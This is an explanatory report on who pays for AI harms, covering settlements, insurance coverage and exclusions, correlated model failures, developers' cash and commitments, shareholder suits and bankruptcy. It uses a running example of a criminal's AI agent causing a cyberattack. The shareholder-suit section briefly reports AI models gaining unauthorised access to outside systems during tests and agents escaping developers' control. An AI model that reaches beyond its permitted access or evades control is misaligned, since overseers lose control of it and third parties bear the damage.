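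A company that settles usually pays without admitting liability, and federal evidence rules generally prevent other claimants from using the settlement to prove that it was liable. A settlement also sets no precedent. Because Anthropic settled, the Ninth Circuit never decided whether Alsup was right to certify the class, so the next developer can contest certification afresh. The law professor Marc Galanter described in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) how companies that are often in court can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win. The published rulings then make the law look more favourable to these companies than their settlement payments would suggest. A frontier developer facing dozens of similar suits is well placed to do this.

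Whether a settlement pays too little depends on whether it is meant to compensate or to deter. A payment of $3,109 is generous compensation for a pirated copy of a book that might have cost $15. The settlement is weaker as a deterrent, because the $1.5 billion total was less than 1 percent of the $183 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic that month, and the company kept the models it had built. An injury settlement is more likely to fall short as compensation, because a family loses far more from a death than an author loses from a lost sale, and a family that needs money soon is less able to wait for a larger settlement.

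A settlement can also shift costs between defendants. In California, a defendant that settles in good faith no longer has to contribute to what the others pay. To assess good faith under *Tech-Bilt v. Woodward-Clyde* (1985), judges compare the payment with the defendant's likely share of the liability but also consider what it can afford. The start-up in the running example might settle for most of its $10 million value. The developer would then lose its right to recover the start-up's $0.6 billion share of the joint damages, and its own bill would fall by at most $10 million. It would lose little in practice, because the start-up could not have paid $0.6 billion. A large software company with the same share of liability would have to offer far more before a judge released it.

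## What insurers cover and exclude

The developer in the running example has $0.3 billion of insurance, which is 7 percent of the $4.25 billion it would owe if it lost at trial in California. Its insurers would pay that $0.3 billion only if its policies covered the claims.

### Which policy covers which claim

Companies insure themselves separately against different kinds of claim. Four types of policy matter most for AI:

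| Policy | What it mainly covers | Example from the cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Claims for injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation | A patient sues the developer |
| Technology errors and omissions | Claims for financial loss from faulty technology or services | A customer sues the start-up over an agent that failed |
| Cyber | The policyholder's own costs after a hack, and claims over leaked data | A hospital restores its network |
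| Directors' and officers' | Claims that a company's leaders misled investors or managed it badly | Shareholders sue after the developer's share price falls |

The victims' own cyber policies may pay out more than the developer's insurance. These policies often cover income a business loses while its systems are down, so they could replace part of the $15 billion in lost business that victims probably cannot recover in tort. An insurer that pays a victim can usually sue in the victim's place, but the economic loss rule would bar the insurer's claim too.

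A company with two policies can also find that neither covers a claim. Technology companies' general liability policies often exclude mistakes in professional services, while errors and omissions policies often exclude bodily injury. If a start-up's faulty AI agent caused a patient's death, both insurers might refuse to pay.

In 2023 the broker Aon compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of insurance policy, a comparison later adapted by the insurance industry's think tank, the Geneva Association (2025). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count makes cover look scarcer than it is, because it includes combinations nobody would expect to be covered, such as patent infringement under an employment policy. In the comparison, general liability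 and product liability policies still covered injury and damage to physical property, which make up nearly everything the cyberattack's victims could recover. But the comparison predates insurers' current AI exclusions.

Some liabilities are uninsurable by law. California does not let insurers cover a policyholder's wilful acts or pay its punitive damages.

### Limits, layers and reinsurance

Few insurers would accept a limit of $300 million for one AI company, so brokers assemble large policies in layers. Suppose the developer pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, one insurer covers the next $50 million, and five others in turn cover $50 million each. On a $200 million claim, the first three insurers would each pay their full $50 million, the fourth would pay $40 million, and the last two would pay nothing. On the $4.25 billion judgment, all six would pay their full $50 million and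 the developer would still owe $3.95 billion.

Many cyber and errors-and-omissions policies deduct legal costs from the coverage limit, so a $100 million defence would leave only $200 million of a $300 million limit for the victims.

Policyholders and insurers also argue about how many events occurred, because some limits and deductibles apply to each event. After the September 11 attacks, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought over whether the two plane crashes were one event or two, with about $3.5 billion at stake. A chatbot developer facing suits over 50 deaths might want to count them as one event, so it pays a $10 million deductible once instead of 50 times.

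Policies also differ in which date determines coverage. General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues much later. The other three types usually cover claims made during the policy year. If insurers add an AI exclusion in 2027, the old general liability policy may still cover a patient's injury from 2026, but the errors and omissions policy may not cover a customer's 2027 lawsuit over a 2026 mistake.

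Insurers buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance. An insurer that reinsures 80 percent of its $50 million layer stands to lose only $10 million. Because insurers depend on this protection, they may have to exclude any AI risks that their reinsurers refuse to cover.

### Little data and changing models

Insurers set premiums by estimating how often they will have to pay and how much. For AI, they have few past claims to study, and the sizes of those claims vary widely. CSIS lists losses ranging from C$812, which Air Canada owed after its chatbot made a false promise, to $1.5 billion, which Anthropic agreed to pay in a settlement. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that most of their answers were based on opinion rather than data.

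Models also change faster than insurance policies. Tracey-Lee Kus, an executive at Aon, says insurers price cyber cover from past claims and sell it in 12-month policies, according to Insurance Times. A developer may replace its model several times in a year, so a claim may involve a model the insurer never assessed. Insurers cannot test some of the most capable models because developers restrict access to them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

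A business knows which model it uses and whether anyone checks the output, but its insurer often doesn't. The businesses with the riskiest systems then have the most reason to buy cover (adverse selection), and insured businesses have less reason to be careful (moral hazard).

Experts disagree about how serious these problems are. The Geneva Association assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and found difficulties with nearly all of them. CSIS interprets the assessment as showing that generative AI fails three of the criteria outright, but it gives two different lists of the three. Only the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information appear on both lists.

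In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assess each risk separately and conclude that false answers and model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, are already insurable. This is more useful than assessing generative AI as a whole, because insurers sell cover for particular losses. But they treat one company's false answers as largely independent of another's, which is doubtful if both use the same model.

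### Thousands of claims from one fault

Insurance works best when policyholders seldom suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. Its average annual cost is

10,000 × 1% × $1 million = $100 million

If the claims are independent, the total will be between about $80 million and $120 million in 95 years out of 100. An insurer with $130 million could pay all the claims in almost any year.

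Now suppose that all 10,000 policyholders use the same model, and that in any year either all of them have a claim or none do. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer must always have $10 billion available. If its investors want an extra 8 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to collect $800 million a year on top of the expected claims. The premium for $1 million of cover rises from a little over $10,000 to about $90,000, which few customers would pay.

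Real losses will fall between these extremes, but even a small shared risk can ruin an insurer. If each policy had a 0.9 percent chance of an independent claim and a 0.1 percent chance of a shared one, the insurer would pay about $90 million in an ordinary year and $10 billion about once in 1,000 years. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 200. An insurer could follow those rules and still go bankrupt when the model failed, leaving most of its customers unpaid.

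Reinsurers normally spread disaster risks around the world, since a hurricane in Florida does not cause an earthquake in Japan. But companies in both places may use the same AI model, so one failure could cause losses in both. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) warns that insurers have not modelled how much of their risk depends on a few developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Leung and colleagues examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that publicly offered cover for a failure affecting many insurers' customers at once.

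They call this the only truly new insurance problem that AI creates, but conventional software has already caused a version of it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in one day. CSIS cites that outage as a precedent, but also argues that cyber losses are limited by each organisation's own systems in a way that AI losses are not. The outage is good evidence that cyber losses can spread widely too.

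An insurer can reduce the danger by limiting how many of its customers use the same model. If it spread 10,000 policies evenly across five models, a fault in one model would cost it $2 billion, instead of $10 billion if all the policies were on that model. This helps less if the models share weaknesses, as they do when the same trick gets past several developers' safeguards.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic can buy

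In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, with Aon's help, had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Dey, summarising the story for Reuters, notes that another source put the figure significantly lower. The sources agreed that the cover was far too small for the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. The full $300 million would have paid a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

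The $300 million figure for OpenAI's cover is more than a year old, comes from unnamed people and includes only cover for emerging AI risks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic plan to use investor funds to settle multibillion-dollar lawsuits* reports that both companies also had traditional business insurance, which might pay some claims, so OpenAI's total cover could be higher.

The broker's view of the whole market is probably better evidence than the disputed figure. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times that the industry lacked "enough capacity" for model developers. Capacity is the money that insurers and reinsurers are willing to put at risk. Kalinich was concerned that a developer's mistake could become "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". By contrast, a large company can buy several billion dollars of cover for its buildings, according to CSIS.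 OpenAI has considered insuring itself through a captive, an insurance company it would own.

A year later, Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its S-1 filing of October 2026, writing that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" that AI incidents could cause (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Anthropic also said in the filing that a single insurer or even the whole industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

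Such filings also list remote risks, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. The company's statement about insurance capacity is more persuasive, because a broker, which earns money by arranging insurance, had already said much the same. Neither account of the filing gives the limit on Anthropic's policies, so readers cannot use them to compare its cover with OpenAI's.

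### The exclusions introduced in 2026

Most American general liability insurers build their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
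|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

In the running example, the start-up's general liability policy could still pay for deaths and ruined equipment with form CG 40 48, but would probably pay nothing with CG 40 47.

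According to Lyons (2026), *Arising Out of AI?*, ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including code. An agent that writes and runs code clearly fits this definition. Lyons also gives the example of a vision system that wrongly passes a whole batch of defective products. The manufacturer would say that the exclusion does not apply because the system sorts images rather than generating them, while the insurer might argue that "pass" is a response. Courts usually resolve real ambiguities in an exclusion against the insurer, but many also interpret "arising out of" broadly, which favors the insurer.

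W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, has filed a much wider exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a claimant's lawyer could remove a company's cover by mentioning AI in a complaint. But claimants usually want the defendant to be insured, so their lawyers have good reason to leave AI out when they can, although they cannot when suing a frontier developer over its model.

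More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, mostly ISO's, and state regulators had approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests by April 2026, according to The Information, cited by CSIS. These figures don't measure how many policies contain the exclusions. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer in insurance disputes, told Jergler that the filings will probably lead to wider use. Nobody has published a national count of the businesses that have already lost coverage. Verisk said in July 2026 that it was considering separate exclusions for AI agents.

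### Policies that do not mention AI

Insurers use the term "silent AI" for policies that neither cover nor exclude AI explicitly. This silence can help a policyholder, because a general liability policy that covers injuries may have to cover injuries that an AI agent causes. But the company may not find out whether it is covered until it has been sued. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 business insurance buyers in six countries, more than 60 percent of medium and large companies thought they already had cover for generative AI risks.

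*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies not designed for them (cited in Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The July 2026 report is by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and co-authors who include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. AIUC insures AI agents, so it benefits if other companies worry about their existing policies. But insurers do seem to be paying some of these claims. The chief executive of Testudo, another specialist, told S&P Global that underwriters were becoming concerned as they paid for risks their policies covered without naming them.

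Coverage can depend on how a policy defines a single word. If a cyber policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor, the insurer may refuse to pay for what a rogue AI agent did. In 2024 criminals used a deepfake video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million. After a fraud like that, crime, cyber and social-engineering insurers could each argue that another should pay, or that the employee made the transfer voluntarily.

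Insurers sometimes win these disputes. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Chatbot developers face similar accusations. General liability policies normally cover only accidents, so an insurer could argue that they don't cover harm from a chatbot that was deliberately designed to be engaging.

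Cyber insurance went through the same stage. After the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. Merck won in two New Jersey courts and settled in January 2024. By then Lloyd's of London had required insurers in its market to state whether each policy covered cyber losses.

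### Specialist AI policies

Some insurers now sell policies that cover AI explicitly:

- **Munich Re** has offered aiSure since 2018. It pays when a model's performance falls below an agreed level, such as a maximum error rate.
- **Armilla**, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, covers false answers, poor performance and some regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer.
- **AIUC** covers failures by AI agents, up to $50 million per customer. It requires certification against its own standard, with independent tests every quarter.
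- **AXA XL** adds generative AI to its cyber policies, including losses from corrupted training data, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models.

These limits suit deployers better than frontier developers. If the start-up in the running example is worth $10 million, a $50 million policy would let victims collect up to $60 million from it. The same policy would pay only about 1 percent of the developer's $4.25 billion.

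Specialist policies may also cover less than their marketing suggests. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI dangers with 26 products and exclusions. Where an insurer had taken a public position, they classed 53 percent of the combinations as covered, 27 percent as silent and 20 percent as excluded. They relied largely on insurers' public descriptions and warn that the actual contracts would show less cover. According to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*, Aon's 2026 report finds that insurers are mostly changing policy wording and selling selected products rather than creating a broad new class of insurance.

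The market could still grow quickly. Gallagher Re expects AI liability cover to develop much as cyber insurance did, though that took about 20 years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data, standards and monitoring. Limits that high would be enough for most claims against a deployer and might cover the judgment in the running example, but they would not cover the $100 billion in direct losses in the paper's scenario of a severe AI event. For that scenario, the paper suggests other arrangements, such as a fund that developers own jointly.

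### The CSIS proposals for building a market

In September 2026 CSIS made four proposals to the US government and state regulators:

- **An incident database.** Companies would report AI failures anonymously, as pilots report near misses, while a new law would make them report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
- **A working group on exclusions.** State and federal officials would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
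- **Independent verification.** Governments would license organisations to check AI systems against common standards, so that insurers know more about what they are covering.
- **A federal backstop.** The government would pay part of the largest losses, after insurers and the AI industry had paid their share.

The database has the widest support. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, academics who are critical of cyber insurers' performance, also want regulators to collect standard data on AI incidents. The deadline is also sensible, because a business that knows it has no cover can buy some or change what it does.

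The verification proposal is more contentious. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for the research. Gabriel Weil, who wants strict liability for advanced AI, objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the checkers would need a public licence and that proposed laws would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but a checker could still be lenient to keep a client.

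Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, think worries about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risks. They are probably right about ordinary errors by individual businesses, and better data would only help that market develop faster.

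They are less convincing about a failure that affects thousands of companies at once. CSIS thinks the other obstacles will be easier to overcome once insurers can see how their customers use AI, but in the earlier example the insurer knew the exact odds and still needed $10 billion. Audits may make a shared failure less likely, but if one happened, the victims' losses would still come together. The backstop addresses that problem directly. CSIS wants to collect loss data before Congress sets the backstop's terms, but data on everyday failures will reveal little about the cost of a catastrophe that has never happened.

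## Paying from investor funds, cash and reserves

After insurance, the developer in the running example would still owe $3.95 billion of the judgment and could pay it from its $100 billion of liquid assets. Anthropic and Google hold more than that, but Anthropic has promised to spend several times its cash on computing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic considered, and what they did

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic might use investor funds to settle claims, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report. According to Dey, OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money as "self-insurance" and had discussed creating a captive insurer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* says that OpenAI could have drawn on roughly $60 billion. By early December 2026, OpenAI had not announced a captive or a dedicated fund for claims.

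One of the newspaper's sources said Anthropic was already using some of its own money for settlements. Its S-1 filing a year later is better evidence, and Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has now paid all but $450 million of it.

The insurers' contribution is less clear. OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of cover, and even that much would have left Anthropic to pay $1.2 billion itself. The insurers could also have resisted paying for deliberate piracy, because California bans insurance for wilful acts. Either way, Anthropic could easily afford it. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

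### What "investor funds" means in law

When an investor buys new shares from a company, the money becomes the company's property, and its managers can spend it on salaries, chips or lawsuits. Shareholders do not owe the company's debts, except in rare cases where a court finds that they abused the corporate form. Otherwise, they can lose only the value of their shares.

Suppose the developer in the running example has 1 billion shares worth $500 each. If it unexpectedly has to pay $3.95 billion, each share should lose about $3.95 in value. A pension fund with 10 million shares would lose about $39.5 million, but the victims could not make the fund pay them. The developer could instead raise the $3.95 billion by selling new shares. The existing shareholders would lose just as much, because they would own a smaller part of the company.

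A company raises money from its shares only when it sells new ones. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors paid about $93.5 billion in its November flotation, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. The $81.3 billion reported earlier left out extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of new shares privately. Anthropic receives nothing when investors trade those shares on the stock exchange, and it cannot make its investors contribute more after a disaster.

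Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may have more freedom than most to treat victims generously. According to its S-1, the board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. But Delaware law, which governs the company, gives those people no right to sue over how the board strikes that balance.

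### How a company accounts for a lawsuit

US accounting rules tell a company when a lawsuit must appear in its accounts. The rule, known as ASC 450-20, depends on how likely the company is to lose:

| Chance of a loss | Meaning | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Likely to happen | Record the loss if it can reasonably estimate it |
| Reasonably possible | More than remote but less than likely | Disclose the claim and estimate the loss, or say that it cannot |
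| Remote | Slight | Usually nothing |

Suppose a company will probably lose between $1 billion and $10 billion in a lawsuit, and no figure in that range is a better estimate than any other. Under American accounting rules, it records the minimum, $1 billion, and discloses that it could lose up to $9 billion more. Under international rules, which many European companies use, it would record the midpoint, $5.5 billion, if every amount in the range were equally likely. The recorded liability for the same lawsuit can therefore be more than five times as large under the international rules.

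Under the American rule, a developer can also leave a serious claim off its balance sheet. In the earlier settlement example, the 40 percent chance of losing is not "probable", so the developer would record no liability, despite an expected judgment of $1.7 billion. It would only have to describe the claim in the notes to its accounts.

Companies have reasons to keep those notes vague. A claimant's lawyer who reads that the developer expects to lose $2 billion is unlikely to accept $1 billion. A developer can also sincerely believe that its training was lawful, in which case it would not usually treat a loss as probable, however large the claim. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that courts have not authoritatively resolved how copyright law applies to training.

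Recording a loss does not set cash aside. The $1 billion entry reduces the company's reported profit and adds a liability to its balance sheet, but the company could spend the same $1 billion on chips the next day. Google's parent, Alphabet, recorded a $3.5 billion charge in the third quarter of 2025 for a European antitrust fine that it planned to appeal. Alphabet gave the authorities bank guarantees instead of cash while it appealed earlier European fines.

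An accounting loss can be just as misleading, by making a developer look less able to pay than it is. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of about $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nearly all of it came from a rise in the value of its convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. The business brought in $3.93 billion of cash over the same six months, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

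### Ways to hold money ready

A developer that wants to be sure of paying victims has several options, which differ most if it goes bankrupt:

| Where the money is | Who controls it | If the developer goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| General cash | The developer's managers | Creditors of every kind compete for it |
| Irrevocable trust | An independent trustee | Victims can usually still claim it |
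| Captive insurer | The developer, under an insurance regulator's supervision | It stays in the captive to pay valid policy claims, but creditors may get any surplus |
| Credit line | The bank, until the developer borrows | The bank can usually refuse to lend |

General cash is the most flexible source of payment, which makes it the least secure for victims. Labelling an account "legal claims" gives them no extra protection if the account is still in the developer's name.

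A trust protects victims best. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP agreed to pay $20 billion into a trust for claims. It paid in instalments and pledged income from its American oil and gas as security for the rest. A trust must be irrevocable to work. Even then, a bankruptcy court can sometimes undo a payment into it if the company was already insolvent when it paid.

BP created its trust after the spill, under heavy pressure from the US government. A developer has little reason to create one in advance. If it put $5 billion in a trust earning 4 percent instead of in its business earning 15 percent, it would give up $550 million a year. Even if an attack were certain to lead to a $4.25 billion judgment, a 2 percent annual chance of an attack would cost the developer only $85 million a year on average.

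A captive can also buy reinsurance directly, which may get the developer more cover than ordinary insurers would sell it. But unlike an ordinary insurer, a captive does not spread the developer's risk among other companies. If the developer paid in $200 million a year, the captive would have about $1 billion after five years, less than a quarter of the judgment. Captives also often lend money back to their owners, if the regulator allows it. If a captive has lent all its money to the developer and the developer goes bankrupt, the captive has only a bad debt to pay claims from.

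If the captive's policy only reimburses the developer for claims the developer has already paid, victims of a bankrupt developer may get nothing from it.

**A credit line** costs little until the developer uses it, but it may be unavailable when the developer needs it most. Banks usually don't have to lend to a company in default, and loan agreements often treat a large unpaid judgment as a default. If the developer does borrow, the bank becomes another creditor. A letter of credit is safer for victims because the bank promises to pay them directly, even if the developer goes bankrupt.

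### Cash and commitments

Estimates of Anthropic's available money vary with what they include. Tully gives $122 billion of cash and short-term investments, while Mowshowitz gives $131 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports $146.6 billion at the end of September, including an unused credit line. Adding the $117.6 billion raised in the November share sales, before fees, brings Nolan's figure to about $264 billion, minus whatever the company has spent since September. Paying the $4.25 billion judgment would use less than 2 percent of that.

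Anthropic has $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. Rijo reports that they extend over about two decades and include $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Anthropic may not have to pay the full amount. Tully found that 70 percent, by value, of the $630 billion in contracts disclosed in October was non-cancellable. That share comes to $441 billion, still well above Anthropic's cash.

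Unlike ordinary debts, these commitments give Anthropic computing power that it can sell to customers. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $11.6 billion in revenue from computing that cost $5.6 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, expects the company to meet its commitments easily if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but thinks it could struggle if demand levels off.

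After a catastrophe, customers might leave just as victims began to sue, while the company still owed its suppliers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing certain obligations could also trigger defaults on others and force Anthropic to repay debt early. A developer might therefore run out of cash long before victims won a judgment, even if it could have paid them comfortably on the day of the catastrophe.

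OpenAI's position is harder to assess because it has not published its accounts. According to AllMind, it submitted a confidential S-1 in June 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says its flotation is now expected in 2027. Its audited results for 2025 reached the press, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. If all of that loss had been in cash, OpenAI would at that rate have used $60 billion of investors' money in less than three years. It has raised much more since, including a round in March 2026 in which investors committed $122 billion.

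| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Alphabet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money available | About $264 billion, including a credit line and the November share sales | No published accounts; $122 billion committed by investors in March 2026 | $126.8 billion of cash and securities at the end of 2025 |
| Planned or promised spending | $895.4 billion over about two decades | About $1.4 trillion over eight years, by Sam Altman's count in November 2025 | $175 billion to $185 billion of capital spending in 2026, as planned that February |
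| Legal claims in its disclosures | $1.5 billion copyright settlement, with $450 million still to pay; unresolved copyright claims | No published accounts | Includes the $3.5 billion charge for a European fine |

The table's figures come from different dates and measure different things, so the comparison is rough. Google's main advantage is its income rather than its savings. Its operations brought in about $165 billion of cash in 2025, so it could earn the $4.25 billion in ten days. Anthropic's operations did not bring in that much in the first six months of 2026.

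### Why a large valuation does not pay victims

At its flotation price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That figure is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. The company received only $117.6 billion, about 8% of the valuation, from the shares it sold that month. Most of the $1.5 trillion is the value of shares that other people own, which victims who win a judgment against Anthropic cannot seize.

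A valuation also reflects the profits investors expect, which a catastrophe could sharply reduce. BP lost about half its market value in the two months after its oil spill. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 600 million new shares at $83 each, but if the price fell to $20 it would have to sell 2.5 billion and might not find enough buyers.

A high valuation still helps victims indirectly. A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose most of its value and still raise more than enough to pay nearly any tort judgment by selling shares. But it can do this only while investors believe in its future, and nothing obliges it to sell shares for the victims' benefit.

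### Shareholder suits

If a catastrophe lowers a developer's share price, its shareholders may also sue, alleging that the company misled them about the danger. These suits usually also name directors and executives, and Sellers reports that Anthropic mentions the rising cost of insuring such people in its filing.

Investors who bought shares in a flotation have the easiest claim. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or a misleading omission, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Damages are based on how far the shares have fallen below the price investors paid, up to the flotation price. In a flotation of 1.127 billion shares, like Anthropic's, a fall of $20 a share would put the maximum at

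1.127 billion × $20 = $22.5 billion

This is more than five times the $4.25 billion judgment and more than all the losses from the cyberattack. The company would probably owe much less, because it does not have to pay for any part of the fall that it can show had another cause, such as customers leaving after the attack. Many investors would also have sold their shares before the fall. People who bought shares later usually have to sue under a different law, which requires proof of intent or recklessness.

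Detailed risk warnings are a company's best defence against investors' claims. By Mills's count, Anthropic's risk disclosures run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's flotation filing. They include the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An investor who bought shares after that warning would find it hard to argue that the company had failed to disclose the risk of a cyberattack.

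But a company risks being sued if it warns investors that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its Google+ social network had exposed users' data, and Alphabet repeated its general warnings to investors without mentioning the bug. The Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue in *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic reduced this risk by disclosing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. OpenAI would be at greater risk if it told investors only that agents might escape, since it has told California that it lost control of them more than 80 times.

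In a suit of this kind, the developer pays investors from the same cash that victims of the original harm are trying to collect, although victims generally rank ahead of shareholders if the developer goes bankrupt. Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, such a suit was settled, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. A payment like that would add to the developer's general cash, which victims could then try to claim.

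## What happens when claims exceed a developer's assets

The developer in the running example can pay the $4.25 billion it owes after the $20 billion cyberattack from its insurance and its $100 billion of liquid assets. Now suppose the criminal's agent does a hundred times as much damage, while the developer has no more money than before:

| | Original attack | Attack a hundred times larger |
|---|---|---|
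| Victims' losses | $20 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Developer owes | $4.25 billion | $425 billion |
| Insurance pays | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Developer pays from liquid assets | $3.95 billion | $100 billion |
| Unpaid | Nothing | $324.7 billion |

After the larger attack, victims would collect about 24 cents for each dollar the developer owed them, and 5 cents for each dollar they had lost. Both figures assume that nobody else has a claim on the developer's money and that its business is worth nothing after the attack.

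### Who gets paid first

Without bankruptcy, the fastest claimants would do best. Those who won the first $100.3 billion of judgments could collect in full, and everyone after them would get nothing. A bankruptcy filing stops this race by freezing lawsuits and debt collection while a court works out what the company owns and owes. In the United States, the money then goes to creditors in roughly this order:

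1. secured lenders, up to the value of the property the company pledged to them
2. the lawyers and others who run the bankruptcy, followed by some wages and taxes
3. unsecured creditors, including injured people, suppliers and most bondholders, who share what remains in proportion to their claims
4. shareholders

Suppose the developer had pledged its investments for a $40 billion loan and also owed $100 billion to computing suppliers. The lender would take $40 billion, leaving $60 billion for victims and suppliers to share. Including the insurance money, victims would collect about 11.5 cents on the dollar, less than half the earlier figure. Suppliers' claims could be large, since Anthropic has $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, but a supplier that can rent the same chips to someone else loses much less than the contract price.

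This order of payment is hard on victims such as patients whose hospital loses its computers. They never agreed to take any risk on the developer, unlike a bank, which chooses its borrowers and can demand collateral or a higher interest rate.

A business that survives bankruptcy can pay more. Creditors often receive shares in the reorganised company, and the old shareholders normally keep nothing unless the creditors are paid in full or agree otherwise. If the developer's business were still worth $100 billion on top of its cash, and it had no other creditors, victims could receive about 47 cents on the dollar. If the business were worth $325 billion, they could receive the full amount they were owed. After the California utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 over its liability for wildfires, it agreed to give victims $13.5 billion, half of it in shares, so the value of their compensation depended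 partly on PG&E's share price.

### Reaching shareholders and parent companies

Limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts. Courts make exceptions, known as piercing the corporate veil, mainly when owners have treated the company's money as their own or used the company to commit fraud. Keeping too little money in the company can also count against them, but it is rarely enough on its own. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court refused to let an injured pedestrian sue him personally on those facts. In 1991, the law professor Robert Thompson studied about 1,600 veil-piercing cases and found none in which a court had held the shareholders of a publicly traded company liable.

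In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company does not owe its subsidiary's debts merely because it controls the subsidiary, but is liable for what it does itself. Google could not avoid a claim over a model it had trained and sold by arguing that a subsidiary was responsible. A cloud company that only owned shares in the developer would usually not owe the developer's debts.

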